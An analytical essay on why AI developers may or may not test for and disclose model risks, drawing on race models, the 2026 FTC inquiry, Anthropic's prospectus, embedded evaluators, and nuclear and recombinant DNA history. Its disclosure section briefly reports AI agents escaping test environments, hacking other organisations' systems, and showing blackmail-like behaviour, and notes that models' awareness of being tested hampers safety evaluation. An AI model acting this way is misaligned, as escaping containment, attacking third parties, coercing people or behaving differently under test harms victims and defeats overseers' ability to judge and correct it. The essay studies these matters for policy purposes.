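A company can also learn about its own model by watching what happens to a similar one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two developers whose models may share the same faults. Each can release its model now, or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to release it. If a released model proves unsafe, the developer can withdraw it.

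In the earlier example of learning from use, a developer could release a model that had a 25% chance of being dangerous, and withdraw it if it proved to be. Releasing it was worth 2.5. Suppose a second developer has a model with the same faults. If it waits while the first developer releases, it learns whether its own model is dangerous without taking the risk itself, and gets 7.5. Each developer would therefore prefer the other to release first, and if neither does, both get 0.

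The calculation changes if the first developer to release takes customers from the second. If the second developer would lose more than two-thirds of its later profit this way, it does better to release at once too. Each developer then earns 2.5, but together they would have earned 10 if one had gone first.

Choi and colleagues call these outcomes insufficient entry and a race to the bottom. As the chance of danger rises, developers first rush when they should wait, then wait when they should release, and finally agree not to release. The race is more likely when the first mover has a bigger advantage and when the models are more alike. It can also arise from fear of missing out, where each developer rushes only because it expects the other to.

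In Choi and colleagues' model, developers may race to release even when each has a perfect test whose result nobody else would see. Each could learn everything it needs by waiting one period, but may release without waiting because it would lose too many customers while it was testing. Better tests therefore may not be enough to ensure that a developer learns about a danger.

Rivals can learn from a company's published safety research without doing the work themselves, just as they can learn from its releases, but the research doesn't expose users to harm. If two companies' models share a weakness, the company that finds and reports it helps the other fix it. This benefits the public, but it also gives each company another reason to leave the work to someone else.

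### What disclosure has cost AI companies

The theory predicts that companies will suffer for disclosing bad news, and some evidence from 2026 fits this. That summer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In October the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also planned to subpoena other organisations and could compel the two companies to testify.

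A company that investigates its incidents carefully has more documents to hand over than one that doesn't. In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, a subpoena takes away the right to stay silent, so the prospect of one could discourage a company from investigating. It is harder to say that the FTC punished these companies for being open. Its investigation also covers other companies, and some of the attacks had victims who could have reported them. The companies might have faced the same questions, or worse ones, if they had said nothing.

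In its prospectus, published on October 26, Anthropic also warned that behaviour resembling blackmail, which some models had shown, could bring regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm", as NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports. So a laboratory finding can cost the company money even if nobody outside the laboratory was in danger.

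Anthropic also warns that its views on safety could expose it to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and that regulators might act against it but not against similar rivals. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists investigations, government contracts and staff visas among the things at stake. If regulators treat outspoken companies more harshly than quiet ones with equally dangerous models, a company that publishes a finding is penalized more than the finding itself would justify.

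A government can also take a model off the market. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the department later lifted the restrictions. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, the threat of such a ban makes a firm investigate only if evidence of safety would prevent or end the ban. If a company expects the government to decide on other grounds, the threat gives it no reason to test.

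Bad news about one company can hurt the others too. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any advanced model could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to test thoroughly, but they all also have a reason to keep quiet about dangers their models share.

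### Could a company gain from alarming findings?

Some critics think companies publish frightening results because doing so benefits them. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into passing rules that would shut out open-source competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, also accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve a company's interests. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports both accusations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has complained of inaccurate claims about the company's policy positions.

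A company that expected a rule requiring expensive safeguards might have an economic reason to want the public more worried than the evidence justifies. A large company may be able to afford safeguards that could ruin a small one, and some safeguards don't work on models that anyone can download and alter.

If companies publish alarming findings that their tests don't support, published findings are less informative than they look. Suppose a company publishes an alarming report every time the test flags a model, and also half the time when the model passes. If the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous beforehand, a report raises that chance to only 15%. It would raise it to 47% if the company published only when the test flagged a model. People who didn't know about the company's motive would overreact to its reports, and those who did might ignore one that was true.

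But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a particular finding is false, and Anthropic's record is hard to explain by this motive alone. In August it disclosed that it had run millions of exchanges with contractors without its bioweapons filters, which embarrassed Anthropic rather than its open-source competitors. It has also told investors that its public positions have made it powerful enemies. On the other hand, it told them that it has backed political groups and will keep doing so. The best way to check any one finding is to let people with no stake in the outcome see the evidence and repeat the test.

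### Reasons to look anyway

The commercial reason Anthropic gives most often is customer demand. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A bank that lets an AI agent change its records needs to know how often the agent makes unauthorised changes, and may pay more for a model whose developer has measured this.

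This works best for harms to the customer. The same bank loses nothing if the model also helps a stranger design a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay for tests of that danger. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it believed the market would reward safe AI, but Wang and Soni report that it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear.

Reputation adds somewhat to the motive. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that for a long time, talking about extreme risks did Anthropic very little harm and set it apart from its rivals. General warnings do little harm to the company that makes them because they apply to every company. A report that the company's own model did something dangerous last month is more damaging, so it is better evidence that the company is willing to publish bad news.

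A company also has reason to be open because people who joined for its reputation for safety may leave, or speak publicly, if they think it is hiding something. On September 8, 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic's prospectus was due, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, although he considered the risk from current models low.

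Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* asked how the company's lawyers would describe such a risk to investors. According to State of AI, a frank description would help anyone who later sued the company, while a mild one would contradict a senior employee. What staff had already said in public gave the company more to lose by staying silent.

Coxon and Hubinger were giving their own estimates of future risks, not revealing secret test results. Their statements show that employees will speak out, but not that they would reveal a hidden finding. A company deciding whether to test has to guess how likely such a leak is. If the developer in the example would lose 10 when a hidden flag leaked, it would be better off running the free test only if the chance of a leak was below about 41%.

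### What the law can require

Requiring companies to test their models stops them from skipping tests, but they can still choose a bad one. Suppose the law requires the developer in the example to run a test and publish any flag. The developer can choose a strong test that catches 80% of dangerous models or a weak one that catches 20%, both with the same rate of false alarms. The strong test flags 17% of all models and the weak one 11%. If a published flag costs the developer more than about 12, it will choose the weak test and release the model whatever the result. To be useful, the law therefore has to set a standard for the test or let someone other than the developer choose it.

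The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to evaluate their models for severe risks and to report the results, along with any serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office. Because much of this information goes to the AI Office and not to the public, a company loses fewer customers over a bad result. But the public has to trust the AI Office to act on what it learns.

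California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. But each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that expects bad news can plan to look less closely. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. A company of that size would obey mainly to protect its reputation and avoid consequences worse than the fine.

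The prospectus is an example of disclosure under a broad legal duty. Securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong, and Anthropic used 93 of 335 pages to do so. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had used 38 pages in its own filing. Long lists are normal because companies may be sued for leaving out a risk and lose little by including an unlikely one. Readers can learn little about which harms are likely from a list that mentions nearly every possible one. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of misalignment as ordinary business matters.

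In some more specific passages, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. It also admitted that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. An investor can learn something from these statements because a company without such problems would not have made them.

SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers. This helps the public learn what a company already knows. But it also makes hidden results more likely to leak, and in the example, a company stops testing if it thinks a leak is likely enough. The protection therefore works better alongside a duty to test. It also makes that duty easier to enforce, because employees know whether the company chose a weak test on purpose.

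### Assessors inside the company

Companies have long invited outsiders to test their models. Anthropic has worked with UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, and it publishes some of its own research on future risks. A company that does this largely controls what the outsiders see and which of its own results it publishes.

Embedded assessors have more freedom. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. "An update on independent evaluators" says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Each works within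 an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These agreements weaken both incentives that worried Polinsky and Shavell. A company finds it harder to hide internal results when an assessor can see them, and harder to avoid learning about risks when the assessor can ask for new tests. The company also commits to the assessment before it knows what the assessor will find. A company that expects mostly good results may gain from accepting an assessor, because customers and governments will believe an outsider more readily than the company itself. If several companies accept assessors, people may begin to suspect those that refuse, much as customers suspect a silent firm in Matthews and Postlewaite's model.

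Redactions are a smaller problem if the assessors can say whether the missing material affects their conclusions. Delays may matter more, because a report published after a release comes too late if nobody can undo it.

Bank examiners have a legal right to access, while AI companies chose to admit these assessors and could decide not to renew the agreements. An assessor that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. A law that guaranteed access would reduce this pressure. It would also cover companies that expect bad results and so have the most reason to refuse access.

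Even a frank report has to reach someone who will act on it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's position in its prospectus is that it will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. If an assessor found a danger that called for a general slowdown, Anthropic might therefore continue at the same pace. The finding's value would depend on whether governments and rival companies also saw it, and how they responded.

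## Can revealing a risk make things worse?

Good's theorem depends on a person being able to keep their original plan whatever the evidence shows. This may not be possible when several people see the same evidence, because the plan may need the agreement of others who have changed their minds. *The Value of Information*, a paper on markets for sharing risk, gives this as the reason more information is not always better in economic models.

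*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) works out the classic case. Suppose two hospitals each earn 100 a year and rely on different AI models. One of the models has a fault that will cost its hospital 64, but nobody knows which. If the hospitals agree to share the loss, each ends up with 68. Suppose also that both dislike risk and value an income at its square root. Each then values its 68 at about 8.25.

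Now suppose a researcher announces which model is faulty before the hospitals have signed an agreement. The hospital with the sound model no longer wants to share, so before the announcement each hospital faces an even chance of getting 100 or 36. The expected utility is (10 + 6)/2 = 8, the same as from a certain income of 64. Each hospital would pay up to 4 to keep the researcher quiet until they had signed.

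The announcement does only harm here because nobody can use it to prevent the loss. Hirshleifer notes that any gain from better production decisions must be weighed against the lost insurance. If the hospital with the faulty model could use the warning to avoid more than about 6 of the 64 loss, both hospitals would be better off, on average, with the announcement. They would do even better by signing first and testing afterwards, because they would then have both the insurance and the warning.

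Later economists found more general versions of the effect. In *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, Schlee (2001) gives a condition under which better information makes everyone who shares risks in a market worse off. According to *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure each other, so even free and exact information can do more harm than good.

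This is probably a minor worry for catastrophic AI risks. People can share a loss only if some of them escape it, so revealing the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone at once destroys little insurance. The effect matters more for ordinary failures, such as a faulty model that costs only some businesses money.

Hirshleifer also showed that private information can be very profitable without being useful to society. If only one investor knew which model was faulty, they could bet against its developer's shares and profit at other investors' expense. But after placing the bet, the investor would gain from publishing the finding, whereas the developer has reasons to keep it quiet.

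### When rivals learn who is ahead

Information can also change how hard people compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

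A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), or half its capability. Weaker teams take more risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, so if it wins, there is a 25% chance of disaster.

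If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the capability gap. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the weaker team would have to reduce its own safety below s − gap. Its payoff would then be at most s − gap, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. These payoffs are equal when s = gap/e, so the leader can choose a safety level up to gap/e without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake it.

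A leader with a capability of 1.5 can therefore be completely safe if its rival has 0.5. If the rival has 1.3, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. Sharing the information lowers the chance of disaster from 25% to zero in the first case and raises it from 25% to 80% in the second.

The table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper.

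| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they do not know even their own capability, because then no team knows it is weak enough to need to gamble. This case has little practical relevance, since companies have to measure what their models can do in order to sell them.

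The choice between the last two columns is more realistic. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, so both teams must be weak. When capabilities are public, the winner can be dangerous even if both teams are strong, as long as they are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls in proportion to 1/μ, so making capabilities public eventually becomes more dangerous than keeping them private. At an enmity of 0.5, this happens when μ is above about 1.67.

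Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the race. If k is a competitor's capability minus its safety level, the first competitor wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is here the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 1, a competitor that drops all its precautions beats an equally capable and completely careful rival 73% of the time. At m = 6, it wins 99.8% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which the smallest lead always wins.

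In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m is above 6. Below that, the safety gained when rivals learn that they are far apart outweighs the safety lost when rivals learn that they are close. Luck makes close races much safer because both sides know that they gain less by cutting corners. A competitor that doesn't know its rival's capability responds less to a greater role for luck, partly because it may still be facing a weak rival that takes large risks.

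Even in a highly decisive race, openness is worse only if capability matters enough. For enmity of up to about 0.6, the condition is

μ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / 3e

where e is enmity again. (The paper prints a cube in place of the first square, but the square follows from its own model.) At an enmity of 0.1, μ would have to exceed about 4.1. Openness is therefore most dangerous among bitter rivals in a race that a small lead decides.

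It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as many AI models are, but no company's lead has yet ended the competition. The losers' models can also cause harm, which in the paper makes the race more dangerous regardless of what the competitors know. Each competitor's precautions still slow it down just as much, but everyone's safety now also depends on the precautions the others take.

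The paper's historical examples illustrate both effects but don't test them. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, who couldn't see the programme's progress, did not race to match it.

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that public information might have prevented the American build-up. But by their own account, the United States had only 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Learning of its lead may have slowed the build-up, but did not stop it.

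Learning that one side is behind can make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) studies two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the state that is behind has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If it is fairly capable and strongly opposed to its rival, it gambles on deploying first, and the danger falls if it catches up. Telling a bitter rival that it is slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than telling it that the race is even.

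### Capability and danger are different news

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model already know exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, and they learn only who is ahead. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about publishing capabilities, but not a reason to hide how dangerous a technology is.

In AI, one finding often reveals both a model's capabilities and its risks. If a company reports that its model can carry out a cyberattack without help, its rivals learn that this is possible and that the company has achieved it, which could make them hurry. They also learn that their own next model may be dangerous, which could make them more careful.

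Stafford and colleagues' model suggests how news about danger alone might affect a race. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time, both states do so. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy only the weaker version.

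An engineer who reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop holding back. A large enough improvement would still reduce the total risk. (These thresholds assume that the states coordinate on the safest outcome available to them, and they depend on the example's other numbers.)

Stafford and colleagues assume that the states know the risk. But states act on what they believe, so a report could have the same effect as the engineer. If both states thought the risk was 21% and researchers correctly told them it was 16%, they would deploy, and people would be less safe. If they thought it was 16% and learned it was 21%, they would wait, and people would be safer.

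In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a company that races. There is no danger while the better model stays within what safety research can handle, but once it goes beyond that, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

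Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit when it races, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Two companies that start level at the safe limit can stay there permanently only if

yearly rate of disaster when racing ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both companies give up by going at the safe pace. If this growth is larger than the risk, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Even if the risk is larger, a company that expects its rival to race forever will race too, unless the risk also exceeds (1 − g)α, the growth that a leader gives up when it slows down alone.

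Suppose racing raises a company's own profit at 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 30%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The two thresholds are then 5% and 20%. (These numbers are invented, and the rate of disaster is assumed to be constant once models outrun safety research.)

| Yearly rate of disaster | Can restraint last if progress is visible? | Can both race forever if progress is visible? | Longest concealment that restraint can survive |
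|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | No | Yes | None |
| 6% | Yes | Yes | 5 months |
| 10% | Yes | Yes | 2.4 years |
| 15% | Yes | Yes | 5.9 years |
| 25% | Yes | No | Any length |

If research raised both companies' estimate from 3% to 10%, restraint would become possible but not guaranteed, because each company would still race if it expected the other to. Raising the estimate to 25% would rule out permanent racing.

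Good news would have the opposite effect. Suppose the companies are holding back because they believe the rate is 10%, and then they learn it is really 3%. They can no longer sustain that restraint, and if both race, the chance of a disaster within ten years rises from zero to 26%. The companies count only their own lost profits, so their learning the truth could leave the public much worse off.

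A warning can also come too late to slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that if models are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave the leader exposed to the danger in the meantime. They also assume that the companies agree on the size of the risk. A warning that only one company believed would have much less effect, since the other would have no new reason to slow down.

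### When hidden progress prevents restraint

The last column of the table covers companies that develop models in secret, so that rivals see them only on release. A company can then break an agreement to go slowly and build a lead before anyone responds. The longer it can hide, the larger the lead and the greater the temptation to break the agreement. In the example, companies discount future profits at 20% a year. If the rate of disaster is 6%, the agreement holds only if models stay hidden for less than about five months. If the rate is 10%, that limit rises to more than two years.

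Openness about capability therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though it often hurts in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and visible progress makes this threat effective. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

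The newer model fits better if companies can respond to each other in time, and AI companies release new systems often enough to do so. But if one advance gave a company a permanent lead, its rivals' later reaction would not deter it, and the older model would fit better. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could shorten the period of concealment by tracking AI systems before release.

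An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies companies that can stop for good but not slow down. If companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster is certain, even when each would have stopped had it known that the other would. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

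More openness between companies doesn't always help. Suppose each company thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop. If it could learn fairly quickly that the rival had stopped, it might wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. When companies trust each other moderately, slightly faster detection can eliminate an outcome in which both stop at once, and much faster detection can restore it. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, though a large one would help.

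### When a finding helps someone cause harm

A finding can also be dangerous because a reader could use it to cause harm. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the risk of harm from spreading true information an "information hazard" and sorted such hazards into types. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be hazardous. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, and so can drawing attention to public information that few people had noticed.

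Safety research on AI can reveal information that helps misusers or rival companies. A paper that describes how to get past a model's safeguards gives misusers a method. A report that a model helped beginners plan a biological attack contains no method, but misusers can learn from it that an attempt may be worthwhile and which model to use. News that a model can automate some kind of research is useful to a rival company even without an explanation, because the company no longer risks spending a year on something impossible.

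The harm depends on what readers would have learned anyway. AI companies advertise much of what their released models can do, so a safety report on one of these adds little to what competitors know. A report on an unreleased model can reveal much more. For example, Anthropic's test score for its internal "Model 2" gives competitors some idea of the company's progress.

Keeping quiet can also cause harm, because a weakness that nobody reports may stay open for a long time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers find a way around a model's safeguards, and that attackers who knew it would cause 10 units of harm a month. There is a 10% chance that attackers already know. The developer could fix the weakness in two months if told about it, but otherwise it would last two years. The table gives the expected harm.

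| What the researchers do | The developer can fix it | Nobody can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 24 | 24 |
| Publish everything at once | 20 | 240 |
| Tell the developer, and publish only after a fix | 2 | 24 |

When the developer can fix the weakness, publishing immediately is slightly better than staying silent, but telling the developer first is much better than either. When nobody can fix it, as with a model that people have already downloaded, publishing the method is by far the worst choice.

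### Telling some people first

The third row is an example of staged disclosure, in which researchers first tell the people who can reduce the danger and tell everyone else later. Computer security researchers handle many software flaws this way. Anthropic applied a similar idea to a whole model when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

Staged disclosure needs a deadline, because a developer has little reason to hurry if the researchers will stay silent indefinitely. If the developer in the example took 20 months to fix the weakness, the expected harm while the researchers waited would be 20, the same as if they had published at once. But a fixed deadline is risky for AI, because a developer may block one way around its safeguards and leave similar ones open. The researchers would then publish a method that still worked with small changes.

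Deciding whom to tell is also difficult. If several companies' models share a weakness, all of those companies need the warning, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Some recipients will also be rivals. They would learn little about who is ahead from a warning about a flaw in safeguards, so sharing it widely seems unlikely to intensify a race. If researchers find a new hazardous capability, they could instead tell a government agency, which could warn the other companies about the danger without saying who found it or how.

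The researchers could also publish their conclusion and leave out the method. In the earlier example, a regulator deciding whether to allow or block a model's release needs to know only whether the model passed the test and how accurate the test is, not which instructions made the model misbehave. Publishing only the conclusion can therefore keep most of a finding's informational value while giving much less help to people who want to misuse the model.

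Even the news that a weakness exists can help attackers. Suppose nobody can fix the weakness in the table, and announcing that it exists raises the chance that attackers find it from 10% to 20%. The expected harm doubles from 24 to 48. The announcement is then worth making only if it prevents more than 24 of harm elsewhere, for instance by persuading another developer not to publish a similar model for download.

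Withholding the method also hurts honest readers, because an outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether the company is protecting the public, protecting its lead or hiding a weak test. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) mentions that OpenAI kept the source code of its GPT-3 language model private to prevent misuse. It also reports Bostrom's concern that competitive pressure could lead companies or states to close off development entirely, which would prevent proper oversight.

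People will trust a conclusion less if they can't check it, which can make it much less useful. Anthropic left many of its indicators of faster AI research out of its public August report. This kept them from its rivals, but readers had to take more of the argument on trust. An embedded assessor who has seen the full evidence can reduce this problem.

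## Did learning about risks change decisions in older technologies?

A finding has informational value only if somebody acts on it. With older technologies, enough time has passed to see whether anybody did, although it is often hard to tell how much the finding contributed. An accident, a lawsuit or an improvement to the technology may have changed the decision instead. The most useful cases are those where the technology stayed just as dangerous but people treated it differently because of what they had learned.

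### Easing the rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. They often grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared they might create an epidemic. They suspended some experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, the highest of which required airlocks and protective clothing.

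Within six months, the guidelines clearly needed revision, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic pathogen. So NIH could have gotten some of the missing information just by asking. In June 1977, a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new evidence about the bacteria, and in September NIH's advisers formally proposed a complete rewrite. The new rules, which took effect on January 2, 1979, exempted many experiments that scientists now judged harmless and required less containment for others.

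NIH allowed scientists to do many of the same experiments with less protection because people had come to believe that the danger was smaller. Nobody had to make the experiments safer first. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the easing of the rules on *E. coli* to the lack of harm from any such experiment up to then. The benefit came from evidence that the risk was smaller, as when a test lets a developer release a safe model that it would otherwise have held back.

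The most direct test of the danger probably had little influence on the advisers' proposal. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned to test whether *E. coli* carrying DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, could infect mice. In May 1977, an opponent sued to block the study, and the court did not rule in NIH's favour until March 1978, after the advisers had proposed their new rules.

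Fredrickson later wrote in a memoir that the Asilomar rules limited experiments so severely that they made it harder to find out what the risks were. This is an example of waiting without learning, because the ban that protected people from the most worrying experiments also covered the ones that could have shown whether the worry was justified.

Politics is the main alternative explanation for the easing. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, scientists lobbied against them, and legislators gradually lost interest during 1977 and 1978. Fredrickson wanted the research to continue, so his account isn't neutral. But political pressure seems to explain the delay better than it explains the direction of the change. The September 1977 proposal went through a two-day hearing, further meetings of experts, a 60-day comment period, another hearing and 170 letters before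 it took effect.

If the guidelines needed revision by the end of 1976, the public waited two years to benefit from what scientists knew. Fredrickson partly blames NIH, which had promised frequent revisions but hadn't set a procedure for making them. In the memoir's foreword, LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's advisory committee, agrees that this failure mattered more than the strictness of the original rules. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most, and thinks at least some of that caution was reasonable given what people knew in 1975.

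### A warning about nuclear reactors

Early nuclear regulators dealt with ignorance by keeping people away. In the late 1940s, a committee advising the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed that nobody should live within a certain distance of a reactor:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A 250-megawatt reactor therefore needed five miles of empty land in every direction. This soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, a remote weapons site in Washington State, according to *WASH-1400*, a history of reactor risk assessment (Bartel, 2016). The committee had justified the formula by the "present state of knowledge", so a reliable estimate of the danger could have greatly reduced the land each reactor needed.

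Such estimates were hard to produce. In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission published a study that found alarming consequences from a worst-case accident, but the agency could not estimate how likely one was. A 1965 update found even worse consequences because reactors had become larger. A contractor then put the probability of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The agency did not believe these numbers and did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the agency refused but promised a new study.

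The new study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took three years and cost $3 million. Its main tool was the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and traces back the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two pumps each have a 1% chance of failing independently, and either can cool the reactor, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a careless mechanic disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who overlooks a shared cause like this can badly underestimate the risk, even with good data on each pump.

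The final *Reactor Safety Study* came out in October 1975. Designers had focused on the sudden break of a huge cooling pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that large leaks mattered less than people had thought and small ones much more. It also identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger. Overall, the team found that accidents were more likely than experts had believed but that most would do less harm.

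The finding about small leaks had little effect at first. The study's summary compared the risks of reactors favourably with those of hurricanes and air crashes, and critics said these comparisons were overconfident. In September 1978, a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that the study's methods were valuable but that it had understated its uncertainties. The committee also said that regulators had paid too little attention to small leaks and human error. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of reactors, withdrew its endorsement of the summary. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the NRC historian Thomas Wellock, quotes an official who recalled that this had "a chilling effect on the staff".

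On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. It was the kind of small leak that Rasmussen's team had warned about. The operators, misled by their instruments, turned off the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident exposed the public to little radiation.

### Why the warning went unused

*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, describes a much more specific warning from a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor. After operators at another plant mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling during an accident, the engineer wrote a memo warning that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances and urging the company to send operators clear instructions. The company still had not sent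 any when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later.

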